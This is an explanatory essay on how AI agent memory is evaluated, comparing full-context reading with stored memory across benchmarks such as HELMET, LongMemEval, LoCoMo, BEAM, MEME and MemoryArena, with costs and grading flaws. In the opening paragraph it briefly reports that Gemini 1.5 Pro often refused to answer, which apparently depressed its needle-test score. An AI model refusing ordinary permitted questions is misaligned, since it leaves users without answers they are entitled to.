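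A low score needs checking before it is taken to show that a model can't find facts in a long context. In HELMET, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored only 36.2% on the plain needle test at 128K tokens, but 91.0% on the synthetic recall tasks at the same length. Its average over the seven categories was 64.4, almost equal to GPT-4o's 64.8. It must therefore have been able to find facts in 128K tokens. AI21's engineers had found that the same model often refused to answer, and something similar may have lowered its needle score.

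A tester can rule out such causes by reading some of the failed answers and asking the same questions without the added text, as BABILong does. If the model answers correctly without the added text but wrongly with it, it is fair to conclude that the model doesn't use such evidence reliably at that length. An agent built on that model may then fail at the last step of memory, in which the model has to use what the system retrieved.

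## Reading a whole history compared with storing it session by session

Long-context scores bear mainly on that last step because of how the tests supply the text. The model receives the text and the question together:

$$a = f(C, q)$$

Here $C$ is the full text, $q$ is the question, $f$ is the model that answers, and $a$ is its answer. An agent with a memory needs two formulas, one for the end of each session and one for the moment when a question arrives:

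$$M_{t+1} = U(M_t, H_t) \qquad\qquad a = f(R(M_t, q),\ q)$$

The first is the earlier update formula without the settings $\theta$. After session $t$, the procedure $U$ combines the old memory $M_t$ with the session's record $H_t$. In the second, the retrieval procedure $R$ selects the parts of the memory that seem relevant to $q$, and the model answers from that selection instead of from $C$.

In the fuller version in Du's *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), the update also takes the agent's actions and their results as input. Du stresses that $U$ can summarise, remove duplicates, resolve contradictions and delete, as well as append text. *Anatomy of Agentic Memory* (2026) describes the same two processes and points out that memory influences the model only through what $R$ retrieves.

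### Writing before the question is known

The question $q$ appears in $R$ and $f$ but not in $U$, which is the write-before-query barrier expressed in symbols.

Suppose a plumber serviced the boiler on 9 October in one user's history and on 12 November in another's. If $U$ turns both sessions into the note "discussed the boiler with the landlord", the two memories are identical, and no retrieval procedure or reader can give each user the right date. In a long-context test, the model would see the original text with the dates, so a good enough model could answer both users correctly.

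An agent can avoid this loss by storing every session word for word and leaving all the selection to $R$, which has the question as input. *LazyMem* (2026) takes roughly this approach. It keeps records close to the original conversations, retrieves many of them, and has a small model condense them once the question arrives. This work then happens while the user waits for an answer instead of at the end of the session.

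Du's example of a rare detail that could disappear after a few rounds of summarising is an instruction never to call the production database directly. *FlexA-Mem* (2026) adds that different tasks need different information from the same history. A question about a past conversation usually depends on a few exact facts, while an agent partway through a long task also needs an overview of what it has done. A summary keeps the overview but loses facts, while a search finds facts but loses the overview. The memory is written before anyone knows which of the two the next request will need.

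### One date in fifty sessions

Fifty sessions of 2,400 tokens make a history of 120,000 tokens, close to RULER's longest standard setting of 128K. In session 12 the user asks for help with an email about her rent and mentions in passing that the plumber last serviced the boiler on 9 October. In session 51 the heating fails, and she asks when the plumber last came. The agent could handle her question in three ways:

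| Method | What the model receives with the question | Tokens | Is the date there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | All 50 sessions | 120,000 | Yes |
| Search | 5 of 600 stored passages, 200 tokens each | 1,000 | If the search ranks that passage in the top five |
| Written summary | About 100 tokens on each session | 5,000 | If the writer kept it |

With the full history, the model has to find one sentence in 120,000 tokens, and a high RULER score at 128K is some evidence that it can. The search discards more than 99% of the text. It will probably succeed here, because the question and the passage both mention the plumber, unless five other passages about plumbers rank higher. The summary of session 12 probably records that the user wrote to her landlord about the rent. With room for only 100 tokens, a sensible writer would leave out the boiler, which was a side remark.

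Yu, Lin and Wu (2026), in *WhenLoss*, measured such losses and got almost the same numbers. They used LongMemEval, whose histories average about 50 sessions and 121,000 tokens, and had GPT-5.2 compress each history to 5,000 tokens. Three models then answered 500 questions under three conditions. On average, they got 53% right when given only the passages that contain the evidence, 44% when given the whole summary, and 38% when given five entries that a search picked from the summary. Compression therefore lowered accuracy by nine points, and retrieval lowered it by another six. A reply counted as correct only if it contained the exact reference answer, which helps explain why accuracy was only 53% even with the ideal passages.

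Their examples resemble the boiler example. One user planned to move to Seattle around mid-March, and the summary recorded this as "relocation plans". Another had dropped an advanced Python course, but the summary listed her as taking programming courses, so the model answered that she was still enrolled.

The loss depends heavily on how much the writer may keep. When the summary was limited to 2,000 tokens, the models answered 33% of the questions from it. With a limit of 20,000 tokens they answered 52%, almost as many as from the ideal passages. The loss also shrinks if the writer guesses well what will be asked. When Yu and colleagues had GPT-5.2 list questions that someone might ask about each session and then save the evidence for them, the score at 5,000 tokens rose from 44% to 49%. The gain was ten points on questions close to one of the guesses and four on the rest. They prompted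 the model for guesses about names, dates, preferences and changes, which are the subject of much of LongMemEval, so guessing may help less with real users.

### MemoryAgentBench

In *Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions*, Hu, Wang and McAuley (2025) adapted long-context datasets for their benchmark, MemoryAgentBench. It splits each text into chunks of 512 or 4,096 tokens and sends them to the agent one at a time, each as a user message with an instruction to memorise it. The agent must update its memory as the chunks arrive, because it gets the questions only after the last one.

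The benchmark has 2,071 questions, on texts that average between 103,000 and 1.44 million tokens, and covers four abilities:

- accurate retrieval, or finding facts in documents, chat histories and novels;
- test-time learning, or picking up a task from examples in the text, such as sorting bank customers' messages into 77 categories;
- long-range understanding, which includes summarising a novel and answering questions about detective stories;
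- selective forgetting, or using the newer version of a fact when the text also contains an older one.

Hu and colleagues compared models that read the chunks in their context window, methods that search the stored chunks, and dedicated memory systems. The search methods and memory systems use GPT-4o-mini unless the table names another model.

| Agent | Retrieval | Learning | Understanding | Forgetting | Overall |
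|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reading | 59.7 | 53.9 | 62.2 | 22.5 | 49.6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, reading | 71.8 | 46.2 | 49.1 | 20.5 | 46.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini, reading | 49.2 | 48.6 | 46.2 | 25.0 | 42.2 |
| BM25 (keyword search) | 60.5 | 44.5 | 35.6 | 25.5 | 41.5 |
| HippoRAG-v2 (search with a graph) | 65.1 | 35.8 | 36.2 | 29.5 | 41.6 |
| MemGPT (memory system) | 34.3 | 40.8 | 22.4 | 15.5 | 28.3 |
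| MIRIX with GPT-4.1-mini (memory system) | 63.0 | 35.7 | 40.5 | 11.5 | 37.7 |
| Mem0 (memory system) | 32.6 | 21.2 | 20.7 | 10.0 | 21.1 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that search is better for retrieving facts and reading is better for learning and understanding. The claim about reading holds up well, since a handful of passages can't convey the plot of a novel, but the claim about search depends partly on the choice of model. GPT-4o-mini has a window of 128,000 tokens, and the retrieval texts average 197,000 to 534,000, so the software dropped the beginning of most of them before the model read them. GPT-4.1-mini, with a window of about a million tokens, beat every search method on retrieval. For four datasets, the results also include GPT-4.1-mini with keyword search. Reading did better than keyword search on events in novels (82.6 against 76.4), summaries (41.9 against 19.4) and film recommendations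 (16.7 against 14.0), and worse on simple updated facts (36 against 51).

The dedicated memory systems did worst overall, although the test put them at some disadvantage. To save money, Hu and colleagues gave several of them chunks of 4,096 tokens on tasks where the search methods got chunks of 512, and smaller chunks generally improved retrieval. Mem0 is also poorly suited to storing a novel, because it is designed to extract short facts from conversations.

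The selective forgetting test uses a long list of numbered facts in which later entries contradict earlier ones, and the prompt explains that higher numbers are newer. No system in the main comparison got more than 7% right when a question combined several facts. Part of the difficulty is reading a long list, even one that fits in the context window. OpenAI's o4-mini, a reasoning model from 2025, got 80% of these combined questions right with a list of 6,000 tokens but 14% with one of 32,000, and both lists were far smaller than its window.

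When a history is split into chunks, an agent has to summarise each chunk before it sees the question, and it can't go back to a chunk it summarised badly. RULER and LongBench don't test this. Chunking changes very little for a model that simply reads the history, because the software joins the chunks together again.

Splitting a long text into chunks does not turn it into real sessions. A chunk ends when it is full, whereas a real session ends because the user has finished for the day. No user returns with a new request, and nothing the agent does with one chunk affects what the next one contains. The agent is also told to memorise the text, so it knows that questions will follow. A user who wants help with an email about her rent doesn't warn the agent that she will later ask about the boiler.

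### When rereading everything works better

With a large enough window, the software could resend every session each time, and the agent would again answer from the full context, $f(C, q)$. If windows keep growing, this raises the question of whether agents need a separate memory.

Reading the whole history is a realistic option for a chat assistant. In *Convomem Benchmark*, Pakhomov, Nijkamp and Xiong (2025) estimate that a user who talks to an assistant for an hour a day produces about 100,000 tokens in four weeks. At that rate, a million-token window would hold about nine months of conversation.

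Their benchmark has 75,336 questions about histories of up to 300 conversations. On the hardest questions, with histories of under 150 conversations, a model given the full history was right 70–82% of the time and Mem0 30–45%. Reading the full history had the largest advantage when the answer required several scattered facts. With 300 conversations and one fact to recall, accuracy was about 84% with the full history and 61% with Mem0. With six facts, it was 83% with the full history and 25% with Mem0.

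*Beyond the Context Window* (Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit, 2026) reports a similar gap. GPT-5-mini answered 82.4% of LongMemEval's questions correctly from the full history and 49.0% from Mem0's stored facts. On LoCoMo, a benchmark with shorter conversations, the scores were 92.9% and 57.7%. In one case, Mem0 retrieved a note that the user did yoga twice a week, although she had later said three times. When the model read the full history, which contained both statements, it gave the newer one.

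Both studies used Mem0 as their only dedicated memory system, and the second used a very small model, GPT-5-nano, to write the facts to be stored. Better systems have since closed much of the gap. In *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 65.6% on LongMemEval with the best memory system and 66.6% with the full history. The result also depends on which model answers the questions. In Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit's tests, GPT-OSS-120B scored only 48.2% with the full histories, about the same as GPT-5-mini with Mem0.

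For histories of around 100,000 tokens, then, the full-context baseline is hard to beat if the model reads well.

### BEAM and histories of up to 10 million tokens

*Beyond a Million Tokens* (Tavakoli, Salemi and colleagues, 2025) introduces BEAM, a benchmark for much longer histories. It has 100 generated conversations of 100,000 to 10 million tokens. A language model drafts a storyline with a timeline, a user, and her family and friends, then other prompts expand it into messages. Each 10-million-token conversation joins ten such storylines about the same person. Each conversation has 20 questions, two for each of ten abilities, including noticing contradictions, following old instructions, putting events in order and declining to answer when the evidence is missing. For most questions, a judge model checks the reply against a list of points that people prepared.

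Llama 4 Maverick scored 24.0% at 100,000 tokens and 25.9% at a million when it read the conversation directly. With LIGHT, a memory system that combines search, the latest messages and running notes, it scored 35.8% and 33.6%, so the memory helped even when the whole conversation fit in the context window.

Models have improved greatly since then. *Qwen-Planner-Agent* (2026), a report from Alibaba, gives BEAM scores for newer models, using a somewhat different scoring procedure. Some of these models read the conversation directly, up to a limit, and the last row adds Alibaba's memory system.

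| Model | 100K | 500K | 1M | 10M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, reading up to 1M tokens | 82.2 | 73.6 | 54.8 | 20.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, reading up to 1M tokens | 74.2 | 63.6 | 51.1 | 22.4 |
| Qwen 27B, reading up to 256K tokens | 76.3 | 43.7 | 40.8 | 23.1 |
| Qwen 27B with a memory system | 78.0 | 71.4 | 74.0 | 65.5 |

The 10M column mostly shows the effect of missing text, so it is weaker evidence for memory than it appears. The software cut off the start of any conversation that exceeded the limit, so Claude received only the last tenth of the 10M conversations. The same cut affected Qwen from 500K onward and explains much of its apparent gain from the memory system.

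The 1M results are a better test of reading a whole history, because Claude could take in all or nearly all of those conversations. It still scored 19 points lower than at 500K, while Qwen, a 27-billion-parameter model with a memory, scored about the same at both lengths. Fitting a history into the window therefore didn't mean that the model could use it. At 500K, though, Claude did slightly better by reading everything than Qwen did with its memory.

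This may change, because GPT-6 Astra, which isn't in Alibaba's comparison, scored 96.3% on MRCR at up to a million tokens. A later model may also handle BEAM's longest conversations. Meta already advertises a 10-million-token window for Llama 4 Scout, but Tavakoli and colleagues left the model out because it needed more computing power than they had. Some agents' histories would eventually exceed even that window. *Memoria-Bench* uses the complete records of research and coding agents, which can run to millions of tokens, and finds that long-context models and memory systems both do much worse on long, noisy records.

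A BEAM score alone can't show whether an agent has a memory system that works. *ATANT v1.1* (2026) objects that a model with a large enough window can pass BEAM or LongMemEval without any memory system. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), for example, reports BEAM results for which the model received the entire conversation and the question in one prompt. Claude's result at a million tokens shows that a large window isn't enough for a good score, contrary to what the objection implies. Still, a BEAM score means little unless readers know whether the model read the whole history or a memory system stored it.

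### The cost of resending a history

Suppose the user with 50 sessions asks one question after each of them, and the software resends the full history every time. The model processes 2,400 tokens for the first question, 4,800 for the second and 120,000 for the last:

$$2{,}400 \times (1 + 2 + \dots + 50) = 3{,}060{,}000$$

A writer that goes through each session once processes 120,000 tokens in total, plus its notes and whatever each question retrieves.

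Caching makes the repetition much cheaper. Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit calculated the cost of asking $N$ questions about one fixed history of about 100,000 tokens, with a 90% discount on text that the service has recently processed:

$$\text{full history} = 0.0265 + 0.0036\,(N-1) \qquad \text{memory} = 0.0437 + 0.0013\,N$$

The amounts are in dollars, at GPT-5-mini's prices. The full history is cheaper for the first few questions because writing the memory costs money up front. From about the tenth question the memory is cheaper, and by the twentieth it saves 26%. These figures hold only if the cached text is still available each time. If it expired between questions, as it might for someone who asks once a week, every reading would cost the full $0.0265 and the memory would be cheaper from the second question.

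A memory system also makes model calls to extract, merge and search facts. Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit (2026), in *Total Recall at What Cost?*, measured the cost of three systems in conversations of up to 400 turns, using two small open models. In one setting, Mastra Observational Memory was cheaper from the start than resending the transcript, while Mem0 became cheaper at turn 82 and Hindsight only at turn 356. In some other settings Hindsight never became cheaper, and with short messages it cost up to 3.3 times as much as the transcript. In other cases, the transcript cost up to 12.7 times as much as a memory system. Even when they saved money, the three systems were not very accurate, answering between 21% and 54% of the LoCoMo questions correctly.

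Reading a long history also makes users wait longer for answers. In tests by Pakhomov and colleagues with 300 conversations, the full-context baseline took 23 seconds to answer, while Mem0 took three to seven. Reading everything was faster only for the first 10 to 20 conversations. Newer models still take noticeable time on inputs of this size. *Twists and Turns* (2026) reports that a simple method that processes about 100,000 tokens took 8.2 seconds with GPT-6 Luna and 38.5 with Qwen-3.8 27B. *MemUse* (2026), a study of long-term conversations with a chatbot, found that the input grew almost sixfold between the first and fourth months when it included the full history, but stayed nearly flat when a search returned only important memories.

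Pakhomov and colleagues recommend reading everything for the first 30 conversations or so, accepting the delay up to about 150, and then switching to search or a mixed method. They also tested keeping the full record but reading it in two steps. A model extracts relevant information from blocks of ten conversations in parallel, and then the same model or another one answers from the extracts. With 300 conversations and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash doing both steps, accuracy rose from 63.5% to 70.8% on questions that depend on one unstated connection, such as a broken ankle that should rule out a hike. When the smaller Flash Lite did the extraction, accuracy was 63.4%, no better than reading everything at once. On questions that depend on two pieces of evidence, the two-step method scored 57.7%, compared with 65.5% for reading everything at once, perhaps because neither piece looks important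 without the other.

### What carries over to an agent's memory

A model needs long-context skill even when it reads only search results, because a search can return a lot of text. In MemoryAgentBench, ten retrieved chunks of 4,096 tokens add up to about 41,000 tokens, and the model must find the evidence among distractors, much as it does in RULER or NoLiMa. For that agent, the score at 32K or 64K tokens matters more than the score at a million, however long its history is. The model that writes the memory also has to read, sometimes hours of logs from one session, but it has no question to guide it.

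Hu and colleagues' results on EventQA, their set of questions about events in novels, give some idea of how much a stronger model helps. When the models read the novels directly, GPT-4.1-mini scored 82.6% and GPT-4o-mini 59.0%, partly because their context windows differ. When keyword search chose the passages, the scores were 76.4% and 74.6%, a gap of less than two points. In MIRIX, where the model also manages the memory, GPT-4.1-mini scored 53.0% and GPT-4o-mini 29.8%. That gap is large, but RULER and LongBench don't test memory management, and GPT-4.1-mini still scored almost 30 points lower than when it read the novels directly.

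## Facts and tasks that depend on earlier sessions

Suppose a long text contains these two sentences, many pages apart:

- The code for the storage unit is 4718.
- The code for the storage unit is 9053.

If a text gave two codes for the same lock, 4718 and 9053, the correct answer in RULER's multi-value task would be both. In a memory test, the user would state the first code in a March session and the second in June, after changing the lock. If she asked for the code in July, only 9053 would be correct. If she asked what it was before the change, the answer would be 4718. Swapping the order of the two codes would reverse both answers in the memory test but leave the RULER answer unchanged.

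RULER's variable-tracking task never gives a variable a second value. If a text set VAR B = A and later changed A, B would keep its old value in most programming languages, because it copied A before the change. With facts about people, changing one often changes another. When someone moves house, her commute changes too, even if she mentions only the move. A model can score 100% on variable tracking without handling either case.

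*MemTrace* (2026) gives separate scores for questions about a fact's current value, an earlier value and the whole sequence of values. With the conversation in its context window, Gemini 3 Flash answered 66% of the questions about current values correctly at two early checkpoints and 40% at two late ones, after the history had grown. Its accuracy on earlier values fell from 60% to 47%, so by the late checkpoints it was more accurate on earlier values than on current ones. Its accuracy on whole sequences fell from 31.5% to 11%.

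### Five kinds of dependency

Memory tests differ in which dependencies between sessions they include. One user's conversations could contain all of these:

- Replacement: a later session changes an earlier fact, as when the woman in the dinner example reports that a doctor has ruled out her shellfish allergy.
- Combination across sessions: to count her client dinners since March, the assistant needs every session that mentions one.
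- Change over time: she reports running five kilometres in 31 minutes in January, 29 in March and 27 in May. To say how much she has improved since January, the assistant needs the first time as well as the latest.
- Knock-on effect: she says that she will commute by train if her employer transfers her to the York office, and later that the transfer has gone through. She now commutes by train, although she has never said so.
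- Deletion: she asks the assistant to forget her former partner's birthday. Later lists of birthdays should leave it out.

A change can also cast doubt on an earlier fact without supplying a new one. If she had reported the transfer without ever mentioning the train, the assistant would know only that her old route is probably out of date. It should then ask her or say that it isn't sure.

### LoCoMo

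LoCoMo and LongMemEval, the two most widely used tests of memory across sessions, both use questions about finished conversations. *Harness the Memory* (Huang, Zhang et al., 2026) surveyed the evaluations of 52 memory systems and found that these two tests accounted for 62% of all benchmark use. The developers of half the systems used only one benchmark and reported nothing about cost or speed.

Maharana, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Very Long-Term Conversational Memory of LLM Agents*, built LoCoMo from conversations between two simulated people. According to Snap Research's project page for the paper, each person is a language model with a personality, a timeline of connected life events and access to the pair's earlier conversations. The two can send each other pictures. Human annotators then edited the conversations to keep them consistent over many sessions.

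*AMA* (2026), which introduces a memory system, describes the set that developers now use. The set has 10 conversations, which average 27 sessions and about 16,600 tokens each, so a million-token window could hold about 60 of them. Of its 1,540 questions, 841 depend on one fact, 282 on several, 321 on times or dates, and 96 on general knowledge as well as the conversation. The set omits 446 of the full benchmark's 1,986 questions. Those 446 are about things the conversation doesn't contain, and the correct response is to say so. Scores on the 1,540 questions therefore don't show how often a system invents an answer.

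LoCoMo covers combination across sessions and reasoning about time. It has no category for replaced facts, and it doesn't test knock-on effects or deletion.

When LoCoMo came out, the models' scores were 56% below the human level overall and 73% below it on questions about time, according to Snap Research. Much of that gap has since closed. Fu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Organize Their Own Memory?*, tested several memory systems with OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna as both writer and reader:

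| What GPT-6 Luna used | One fact | Several facts | General knowledge | Time | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full conversation | 94.2% | 80.9% | 45.8% | 72.6% | 84.2% |
| SoMem | 94.5% | 83.3% | 59.4% | 88.2% | 89.0% |
| E-mem | 92.8% | 85.1% | 58.3% | 78.8% | 86.3% |
| Mem0 | 83.8% | 77.0% | 53.1% | 82.2% | 80.3% |
| A-Mem | 62.8% | 55.7% | 41.7% | 62.3% | 60.1% |

Fu and colleagues developed SoMem, a system in which an agent writes linked notes organised by topic. Each statement in a note carries a date and a reference to the original message, and software then sorts the statements into a timeline. SoMem probably did so much better than the full conversation on questions about time because the writer had already worked out when things happened. However, Luna answered without extended reasoning, and might have closed some of the gap if it could have worked out the dates first. SoMem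 scored 92.7% with DeepSeek V4 Flash as writer and reader.

### LongMemEval

*LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses conversations between a user and an assistant, which are closer to what a deployed agent has to remember. A language model drafted questions about 164 attributes a user might have, in categories such as belongings and life events. People then rewrote all the questions and broke each answer down into the facts it depended on.

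Two models then generated a session around each fact, with the simulated user mentioning it only in passing. For example, the user asks for help with car insurance rather than announcing that she has bought a car. People edited these sessions too. A program creates each history by mixing the evidence sessions for one question with unrelated chats and giving every session a date.

The benchmark has 500 questions, and the evidence for one question can span up to six sessions. The shorter version has about 115,000 tokens of history per question in about 50 sessions, and the longer version has about 1.5 million tokens in 500 sessions. The questions involve facts that have been replaced, information combined from several sessions, and reasoning about time. Thirty of them rest on a false premise that the assistant should notice.

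In 2024, GPT-4o answered 87.0% of the questions correctly when it received only the evidence sessions, and 60.6% when it received the full shorter history. Llama 3.1 70B fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Wu and colleagues also typed the histories for 97 of the questions into ChatGPT, shortened to three to six sessions each, and asked each question in a new session. ChatGPT with GPT-4o answered 58% correctly from its memory, while GPT-4o answered 92% correctly when it could read the same sessions directly. Wu and colleagues found that ChatGPT tended to overwrite important information as the chats continued.

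Reading the full history now works much better. In He, Zhoubian and colleagues' *Memory Tax* (2026), GPT-5.6 Luna scored 84.0% with the full shorter history, 90.0% with passages from two rounds of search, and 92.8% with only the evidence. Eleven dedicated memory systems scored between 63% and 84% with the same model. He and colleagues traced some of the losses to facts that the systems had dropped or distorted when writing entries. In other cases the systems had kept the fact but split it between entries or reworded it, which made it harder to find by search.

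Some developers report higher scores for their own systems. *Agent Zero Memory* (2026) gives 95.6% with GPT-5.5, and its scores with eight different models are all within 3.4 points of each other. *Scalaris* (2026) compares results by type of question:

| System and reader | Replaced facts | Several sessions | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zep, GPT-4o | 83.3% | 57.9% | 62.4% |
| Hindsight, GPT-OSS-120B | 92.3% | 81.2% | 85.7% |
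| Scalaris, Qwen3-32B | 89.7% | 92.5% | 94.0% |

Zep already did fairly well on replaced facts, and most of the improvement since then has been on the other two types. This suggests that a good memory system can usually give a fact's current value when the user has stated the change outright.

But finding the relevant sentences in LongMemEval is fairly easy, because most of the other sessions have nothing to do with the question. In *Memory Tax*, He and colleagues tried simple searches on a range of memory benchmarks. A search that only matched rare words scored above 50% on some of them. When such a search already answers most questions, a memory system has little to gain from reorganising the history and can still lose facts in the process. The paper also includes MINT-Eval, a benchmark with more complex questions. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 34.5% on it with two rounds of search, up to 38.4% with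 a memory system, and 39.7% when it read the whole history.

### Wrong answers, lenient grading and short histories

In *We audited LoCoMo* (2026), penfieldlabs reports errors affecting 99 of the 1,540 answers in LoCoMo's key, or 6.4%. One answer names a Ferrari 488 GTB, but the conversation mentions only "this beauty" and the picture's caption describes a red sports car. The car's name comes from a search phrase that no memory system receives. In 24 other questions, the key attributes a statement to the wrong speaker. A system that made no mistakes would score about 93.6%, so SoMem's 92.7% with DeepSeek may be close to the most that LoCoMo can measure.

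Grading is another weakness. Published evaluations commonly use GPT-4o-mini as the judge, as Fu and colleagues did. When penfieldlabs gave this judge deliberately wrong answers that stayed on the right topic, it accepted 63% of them. It caught about 89% of specific errors, such as a wrong name or date, but often passed vague answers that contained none of the required details. A system that finds the right conversation but retrieves no precise details from it could therefore score too high.

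Penfieldlabs goes too far in concluding from this that score differences smaller than 63% can't be interpreted. The 63% is the judge's error rate on answers written to fool it, and ordinary systems don't answer every question that way. We can still use the same judge to compare two systems that give similarly specific answers, though a gap of two or three points means little when 6% of the answer key is wrong. Model grading can also work well. Wu and colleagues found that their judge, GPT-4o with a separate prompt for each type of question, agreed with human experts more than 97% of the time.

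Another objection, raised by *ATANT v1.1* and penfieldlabs, is that a model can read LongMemEval's shorter version whole, without any memory system. But a system that keeps only its notes still has to write, store and retrieve them, however short the history is. The short length does prevent any conclusion about a store that has grown for years. The longer version, at 1.5 million tokens, exceeds a million-token window, but the results in *Memory Tax* and *Scalaris* are for the shorter one.

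Language models wrote most of the dialogue in both benchmarks, so testers know the answers without using anyone's private conversations. LongMemEval is less artificial than a list of facts because facts come up indirectly in its conversations. Real conversations are probably still messier, because users contradict themselves, don't mention changes and return to old topics. A history padded with unrelated filler is therefore likely to be easier to search than a real one.

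### When one change alters another fact

*MEME* (2026), from researchers at KAIST, the University of Tübingen and NAVER AI Lab, tests deletion and how a change to one fact affects others, as well as ordinary recall. Each of its 100 histories contains about 35,000 tokens and concerns either a user's personal life or a software project. The researchers drew up a network of facts for each subject, with links showing which facts depend on others. Under one rule, if the user's health condition changes to high blood pressure, her medication changes to Thrynexol, an invented drug.

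A program works out the correct answer for a dependent fact $v$ after a change in the fact it depends on, $p$:

$$v^*=\begin{cases}\phi_v(p^*) & \text{if the user stated a rule } \phi_v\\ \text{uncertain} & \text{if she stated no rule}\end{cases}$$

Here $p^*$ is the new value of $p$. MEME calls the first case Cascade and the second Absence. If a chain has several links, the program applies the rules one after another. A system gets credit for either task only if it also answered correctly before the change, which excludes systems that never stored the fact.

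The researchers tested six memory systems with GPT-4.1-mini as writer and reader. The systems averaged 62% on repeating a stored fact exactly, 35% on listing all the values a fact had had, 17% on deletion, 3% on Cascade, and 2% on Absence. The low Cascade and Absence scores can't be explained by some systems being poor at everything, because keyword search scored 100% on exact recall but only 2% on Cascade and 0% on Absence.

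Storing all the facts isn't enough either. With the complete history in its context window, GPT-4.1-mini scored 100% on exact recall but only 3% on each of the two dependency tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 5% on Cascade and 34% on Absence. The questions are answerable, since Claude Opus 4.7 scored 91% across all six tasks when given only the relevant facts. Models tended to give the old value, which the text states directly, even when the context included both the rule and the change.

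The standard prompt may have encouraged this, because it asked only for the value. In a test on 20 histories, the researchers replaced it with a prompt that told the reader to find the rule, check whether the source had changed and then answer. With embedding-based search, accuracy rose to 34% on Cascade and 42% on Absence. However, the new prompt tells the reader how to solve the task, and it made the same system worse at exact recall. Retrieving more passages and removing the unrelated chats did not improve accuracy on Cascade.

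The largest improvement came from a stronger writer. The system, MD-flat, keeps all its notes in one text file. The researchers let Claude Opus 4.7 manage the file in place of GPT-4.1-mini, with Claude Sonnet 4 answering the questions in both cases:

| Task, on 20 histories | Notes by GPT-4.1-mini | Notes by Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact recall | 95% | 60% |
| Combining facts | 65% | 80% |
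| Listing all past values | 70% | 20% |
| Deletion | 20% | 80% |
| Cascade | 0% | 32% |
| Absence | 8% | 60% |
| Cost per history | $0.065 | $1.52 |

When Opus recorded a fact, it also noted what the fact depended on. When something changed, Opus found the facts that depended on it and rewrote them, so the reader later found the new value stated directly. Inside Mem0, the same model scored only 3% on Cascade and 0% on Absence, because the short facts that Mem0 stores omit the conditions they depend on.

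The fix costs 23 times as much and lowers scores on two other tasks, past values and exact recall, probably because rewriting notes in place removes old values and exact wording. Keeping a dated log alongside the current notes might prevent this loss, much as SoMem keeps the original messages.

These results come from two networks of facts, and the comparison of writers uses only 20 histories, although a repetition with three random seeds put the systems in the same order. MEME has also had label errors, and the researchers removed ten Absence questions after finding that the conversations did state the new value. The models tested are not the newest, so the 3% and 2% describe those systems and not a fixed limit on agent memory.

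### Using earlier results to act

Users often want an agent to use what it remembers to complete a task, and may never ask it to recall the information directly. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) introduced MemoryArena to test this use of memory in *Benchmarking Agent Memory in Interdependent Multi-Session Agentic Tasks*. It has 701 tasks, each divided into subtasks that the agent carries out in separate sessions. Later subtasks omit information that the agent needs and must remember from earlier ones.

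In a shopping task, the agent might buy a 75-inch television in one session and choose a stand in another, where some of the stands on offer are too small for it. In the travel tasks, one person has a fixed itinerary and five to eight others join in turn. A newcomer may want dinner with another traveler, Rebecca, on the second day, or a hotel with a higher rating than hers. The search tasks add one condition at a time to a question. For the mathematics and physics tasks, experts split long derivations from research papers into steps that build on each other.

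The table shows the share of tasks that GPT-5-mini completed with three kinds of memory:

| Task | Number | Sessions | Full history | Mem0 | Embedding search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 150 | 6 | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Group travel | 270 | 5–9 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Web search | 221 | 2–16 | 6% | 24% | 23% |
| Mathematics | 40 | 2–16 | 21% | 18% | 25% |
| Physics | 20 | 2–12 | 50% | 25% | 50% |

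He, Wang and colleagues contrast these results with near-ceiling scores on LoCoMo. Mem0 reached 80% on LoCoMo but completed none of the shopping or travel tasks, though the first result used GPT-6 Luna and the second used GPT-5-mini. Remembering what someone said is evidently not enough to act on it correctly over several sessions.

Forgetting explains only part of the low completion rates. With the full history, Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 79% of the individual purchases right but completed only 12% of the shopping tasks. Even with independent errors, that accuracy would yield all six correct purchases just 24% of the time. In the travel tasks, every itinerary has 30 slots to fill, and no method completed any task. Even the agents that kept the whole history in the context window, and so had the information, failed to satisfy all the constraints.

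Memory mattered more in the web search tasks, where the records averaged 122,000 tokens. Accuracy fell in later sessions for every method, but it fell faster for agents that reread everything than for those with a search tool or a separate memory. In tasks that required exact details, such as an earlier lemma or a particular time slot, searching the original text worked better than using memory systems that condense it.

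Memory systems don't automatically help newer models. *Memory Matters, but Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026) measures how much progress models make on a task with and without memory. Claude Opus 4.8 had a mean score of 0.306 without memory and 0.351 overall. Mem0 helped GPT-5.5 more than it helped Claude, and no system reliably improved Gemini 3.5 Flash.

Some evidence also suggests that answering and acting call for different amounts of retrieved text. In *Harness the Memory*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues varied how many stored items a model received. On LoCoMo, all four storage methods in this experiment did better with 20 items than with one. On ALFWorld, where an agent carries out household tasks in a simulated world, four of five methods did worse with five items than with one. This may be because, in the one model measured, adding items increased attention to the retrieved text and reduced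 attention to the current situation, which matters more in a household task.

### When the stored history is out of date

In LongMemEval, the user tells the assistant about each relevant change. In practice, a membership can expire or a restaurant can close between sessions without anyone mentioning it. The newest value in memory is then out of date, and the agent can find the current one only by checking outside its memory.

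*MOMENTO* (Merin, Anugraha and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents do this on 161 service tasks, such as making reservations and placing orders. People acted out the earlier sessions, and a language model plays the user in the final one. The agent can search the past sessions and use tools to look up or change information in a database.

A run counts as successful only if the database ends in the correct state, the reply satisfies the user and the agent has called the required tools in the right order. Merin and colleagues ran every task three times. The best model, Google's open Gemma 4 31B, succeeded at least once on 78% of the tasks but all three times on only 48%, so its success varied between runs on 30% of the tasks. GPT-5.4-mini was close behind, at 75% and 45%.

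Missing tool calls were the most common failure. The ten tools that agents most often left out were mostly for checking or retrieving information, such as a user's membership benefits. Merin and colleagues infer that agents treat the old history as a reliable guide to the user's present situation. For example, an agent that remembers a membership from March may not check whether it is still valid in June.

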